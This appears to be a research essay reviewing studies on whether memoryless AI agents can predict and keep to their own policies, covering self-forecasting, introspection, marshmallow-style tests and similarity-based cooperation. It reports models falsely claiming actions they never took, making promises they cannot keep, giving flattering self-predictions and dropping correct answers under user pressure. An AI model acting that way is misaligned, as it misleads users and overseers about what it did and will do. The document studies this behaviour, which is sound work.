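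Agents with the same weights can still choose differently, because most pick their words partly at random. If an agent knows that it resists 80 per cent of the time, with each choice an independent draw, its present choice is no evidence about the next one, but it is evidence if the agent is unsure of its rate. If the agent considers every rate equally likely (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1), its signal strength is 1/3. For an agent with memory, the signal strength would shrink as its record grew, but an agent that forgets everything starts from 1/3 each time. In the example with 60 and 100, 1/3 is just above the 0.31 that an agent looking a year ahead needs. The calculation assumes that the agent cares about the rewards in later sessions and has no other information about its own conduct.

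Agents can also be wrong about what they will remember or do later. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests, such as to send a reminder tomorrow or remember a fact for next time. A response failed if it promised something the agent had no means of doing, claimed an action the agent hadn't taken, or made a feasible promise without calling the tool needed to keep it. Four open-weight models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses when they had no tools and no description of their situation. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also served as the judge. When the open-weight models had no way to meet a request, telling them what they could do after the conversation nearly halved their failures.

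A resolution to act differently next time can be empty in the same way. If the agent's weights stay the same and the next session has no record of the resolution, the agent will choose as though it had never made it.

### Forecasting its own behaviour

To use the evidential argument, an agent also needs some idea of how it will choose later. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well nine models from six developers could predict their own behaviour. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for twelve configurations in total. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to users. In one, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each exam subject. They then correlated these rates with the model's predictions. A correlation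 of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its record in other parts of the evaluation | +0.19 |
| A separate model acting as analyst | The same record | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
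| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nothing from the model itself | +0.53 |

The test items helped, but the models did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. Their answers about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly apply a general theory of how AI assistants behave. The models made more flattering predictions when they were named as the subject. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, the rates they predicted from a description were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

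As a small exception, predictions made from the test items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour after allowing for how other models behaved. This might reflect some self-knowledge, or just a better reading of the items. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

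These experiments don't measure signal strength, but they give little reason to trust a model's own estimate of it. The flattering bias could also weaken the model's reason to resist temptation, because if it predicts that it will behave well even after a lapse, its present choice is weaker evidence of its later behavior.

### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to fix this by training a model to predict its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily each one agreed with statements. All four became better at predicting this tendency in situations left out of the training, but the training also changed the tendency. The average shift was 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B, whose predictions after training therefore partly described its earlier behavior.

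Accurate self-prediction is therefore a fixed-point problem here too, although the forecast changes behaviour through training rather than through the model's beliefs while deciding. Developers could measure the trained model again and repeat the process, which would settle if each round changed behaviour less than the one before. Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round. The improvements did not spread widely to other kinds of behaviour.

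In 2025 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses to single prompts, and took the results as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar later repeated this kind of training with 30,000 examples. Llama's accuracy on new categories of behaviour rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, which supports the original finding, but the correlation between its self-reports and its broader tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

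They hypothesize that a model may already represent its coming response while it processes a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information. They haven't tested this by examining the models' internal activity. If they are right, a model could predict its next act well and still know little about its policy, because no single response shows how often the model acts a certain way across many situations.

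### Knowledge of a single response

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models have some self-knowledge about single responses. Models were asked to predict a particular word of their next answer, or to identify which of several similar questions had produced an answer they gave. They generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

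One of their tasks comes closer to predicting a later decision. A model had to predict, without reasoning step by step, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after such reasoning. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so it was doing more than repeating its first impulse. An agent could use this ability to foresee where deliberation would lead. But the model was shown the dilemma, whereas an agent considering a policy has to predict its choices in situations it hasn't yet seen.

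A model may also have some access to its earlier intentions within a session. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the unrelated word "bread" into an answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to have checked something other than the text when judging whether the answer was its own.

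This ability is unreliable. In another experiment, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a concept that Lindsey had added to their internal activity only about 20 per cent of the time, even at the best settings. The ability also wouldn't help in a new session without memory, because the earlier internal activity would be gone.

### Asking a fresh copy

An agent deciding whether to resist has to consider how it would choose under different conditions. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B did this badly. They gave the models 520 descriptions of people who needed a yes-or-no decision, for example on a loan, and each description mentioned the person's race and gender. They also asked for decisions on the same cases without those details, to see how each model actually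 chose without them.

The details moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. When Christian and Mazor asked it to answer as it would have without knowing the details, the gap between its answers and its real uninformed ones grew to 9.24. For Qwen, the gap grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

Unlike a person, a model can find out what it would have decided without certain details by asking a copy of itself that has not seen them. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool that sent a question to the same model in a fresh session. When asked what they would have decided without the details, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35 per cent of cases and Qwen in 8 per cent. When given the copy's answer directly, the models usually followed it.

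An agent could use the same method to predict how it will act when tempted, for instance by giving the choice to 100 fresh copies of itself and counting how many resist. But the results would weaken its evidential reason to resist, just as a long record of its own choices would.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

A model may keep to a plan even if it cannot predict its own behaviour well. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model chose whether to wait or eat. It received one marshmallow if it ate at any step and two if it waited to the end.

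Bogdanov and colleagues ran the test 84,540 times with eight models. They varied whether the model could see what other agents did, whether it had to question itself before choosing, the age of the character it played, and how much that character liked marshmallows. Models ate early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6 per cent. The paper gives 17.6 per cent, which appears to be an average across the conditions. About 6 per cent ate at the first opportunity.

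The next table covers the 13,780 early choices for which the researchers could classify the model's stated reason. It also shows how often a reason contradicted itself by supporting both waiting and eating.

| Model | Classified early choices | Contradictory reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 0.0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 267 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 934 | 0.5% |
| Devstral-Small-2505 | 1,183 | 4.6% |
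| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,123 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 3,350 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4,545 | 0.5% |

The models differed greatly, but their assigned characters also had a strong effect. The odds of eating the marshmallow at a given step were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for an older person as for an adult. For models given no instruction about liking marshmallows, the odds were about a quarter of those for models playing a character who craved them. Many decisions to eat early may therefore reflect a model playing its assigned character rather than failing to follow a plan. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

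Impulse or craving accounted for 37.4 per cent of the stated reasons, and weighing costs against benefits for 34.4 per cent. Tiredness or boredom made up 10.6 per cent overall, but 19.7 per cent in the last six steps. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that the models really tired and think they probably reproduced the way people talk about self-control, though the task also makes tiredness a more natural excuse after a long wait. The category closest to "just this once", treating the moment as a special opportunity or exception, accounted for only 0.8 per cent.

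Requiring a model to question itself raised the odds of eating by about 10 per cent. This fits Holton's advice against reopening a resolution, but the effect is small and the task did not require the models to form a resolution first.

The test provides little evidence about the evidential argument, because a model doesn't need to predict its later choices. If it waits now and gives in at the next step, it still gets one marshmallow, so unless it dislikes waiting or discounts the reward, waiting now can't leave it worse off, even if it is certain to give in later. Each prompt also included the session history, so a model could have kept waiting simply because its earlier answers were part of the text it was continuing.

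### Removing the stored plan

Stored notes could help an agent whose task is too long for one context, or whose sessions start without memory. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested the effect of removing a stored plan from an agent that played games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must discover the rules. In this agent, a language model proposed goals and actions, while ordinary code checked the model's claims, kept records and stored the plan for the agent to consult.

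The agent's abandonment score was 0.00 with the stored plan and 1.00 without it. Removing a different aid, which kept goals linked to the objects they concerned, left the score at 0.00. These results come from three runs of each version on a single game, and only two of the three runs without the stored plan produced a score. The agent completed no level in any of the project's 52 runs, so nothing suggests that keeping to the plan helped it play well.

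In the version without the store, code worked out which plan the full system would have adopted but did not show it to the agent. The agent scored 1.00 because its actions didn't match that plan. This shows that the model did not arrive at the same course of action by itself, but not that it would drop a plan it could remember.

Arjmandi calls the store external, and it is outside the language model, but whether it counts as external precommitment depends on what it does when the model chooses. If the agent reads the stored plan and can disregard it, the store is only memory. Code that carries out the plan whatever the model now proposes would be external precommitment for the model, although someone who regards the model and code together as the agent could call it part of the agent's own decision procedure. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reminding the model from the effect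 of constraining it. A further version could test reminding alone by showing the model its old plan as plain text and leaving every action open.

### Cooperating with similar agents

The closest evidence on whether models treat their choices as signs comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

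| Model | Effect of a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% at higher scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both acts at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

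Judging by their written reasoning, many models cooperated to improve their own result, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice. The models rarely showed concern for the players' combined welfare. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as a causal decision theorist would, treating the other player's choice as beyond its control even at 100 per cent similarity.

The score was also ambiguous. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If a score of s means that the other player copies the model's act with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is better when s is above 50 per cent. If it means that the other player otherwise does the opposite of what the model does, the threshold is 75 per cent. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common.

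Some results are hard to explain as evidential reasoning. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. The word "similarity" may therefore encourage cooperation partly by association.

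Even a model that reasons evidentially when it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself might not resist temptation. In that game, the other player's choice directly changes the model's payoff, and the experimenter states how closely the two players' choices are related. An agent facing temptation has to care about what its later sessions receive and estimate for itself how closely its present choice is related to its later ones. Those later choices may also come with different instructions, a different history or a different number of choices left, and the agent could use any of these differences as an excuse to treat the present choice as an exception.

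These differences nearly disappear if every session starts with exactly the same text and no memory. Like the absent-minded driver, the agent then can't tell which session it is in, so it can't make an exception for the present choice. Even a date in the prompt would make an exception possible again.

### Rules that developers build in

Developers can try to make a policy consistent across sessions by training it into the weights. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants them to have. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, since rules can't cover every situation. But it recommends clear rules when mistakes would have severe consequences, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation".

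Manipulation is a particular problem for an agent without memory. If a user finds an argument that persuades it to make an exception, other users can repeat the argument in other sessions, and the agent, not recognising it, may accept it every time. A rule that the agent refuses to renegotiate works like a bright line, and likewise sometimes forbids justified exceptions.

Anthropic also warns that training on a narrow rule can change how a model understands itself. For example, a model might learn to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. It might then come to see itself as more concerned with protecting itself than with helping. People may draw similar conclusions about their character from their own acts, as in Ainslie's theory, but the model would draw its conclusion from training.

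Training resembles external precommitment because someone else carries it out in advance. After training, though, nothing outside the model has to remove or penalise an option. The policy works through the model's own dispositions, and it can fail as a person's character can. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

### A test of resisting as a sign

None of these experiments tests whether a model resists now because it treats resisting as evidence that it will resist later. In the marshmallow test, the model chooses repeatedly but has no reason to treat one choice as evidence about later ones. The similarity study gives the model a reason to treat its choice as evidence about another choice, but a different player makes that other choice.

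Language models would suit a direct test better than people do, because an experimenter can start each session without memory. The model would choose between a small benefit for a user now and a larger one later, after being told that the same choice will recur in sessions with no record of this one. The experimenter would first need to find a version of this choice in which the model takes the small benefit when no later choices remain. The experimenter would then tell the model in some sessions that the same model will make the later choices, and in others that an unrelated model will. The benefits would go to the same user in both cases, so the model would have equal reason to care about them.

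The present choice could not affect the later ones under either prompt. If the model resisted more often when the later choices were its own, this would suggest it was treating its present choice as evidence about them, or reasoning that a single procedure determines all the choices. A third prompt with irrelevant information about similarity would help rule out the kind of association that may have influenced Kundu and colleagues' results.
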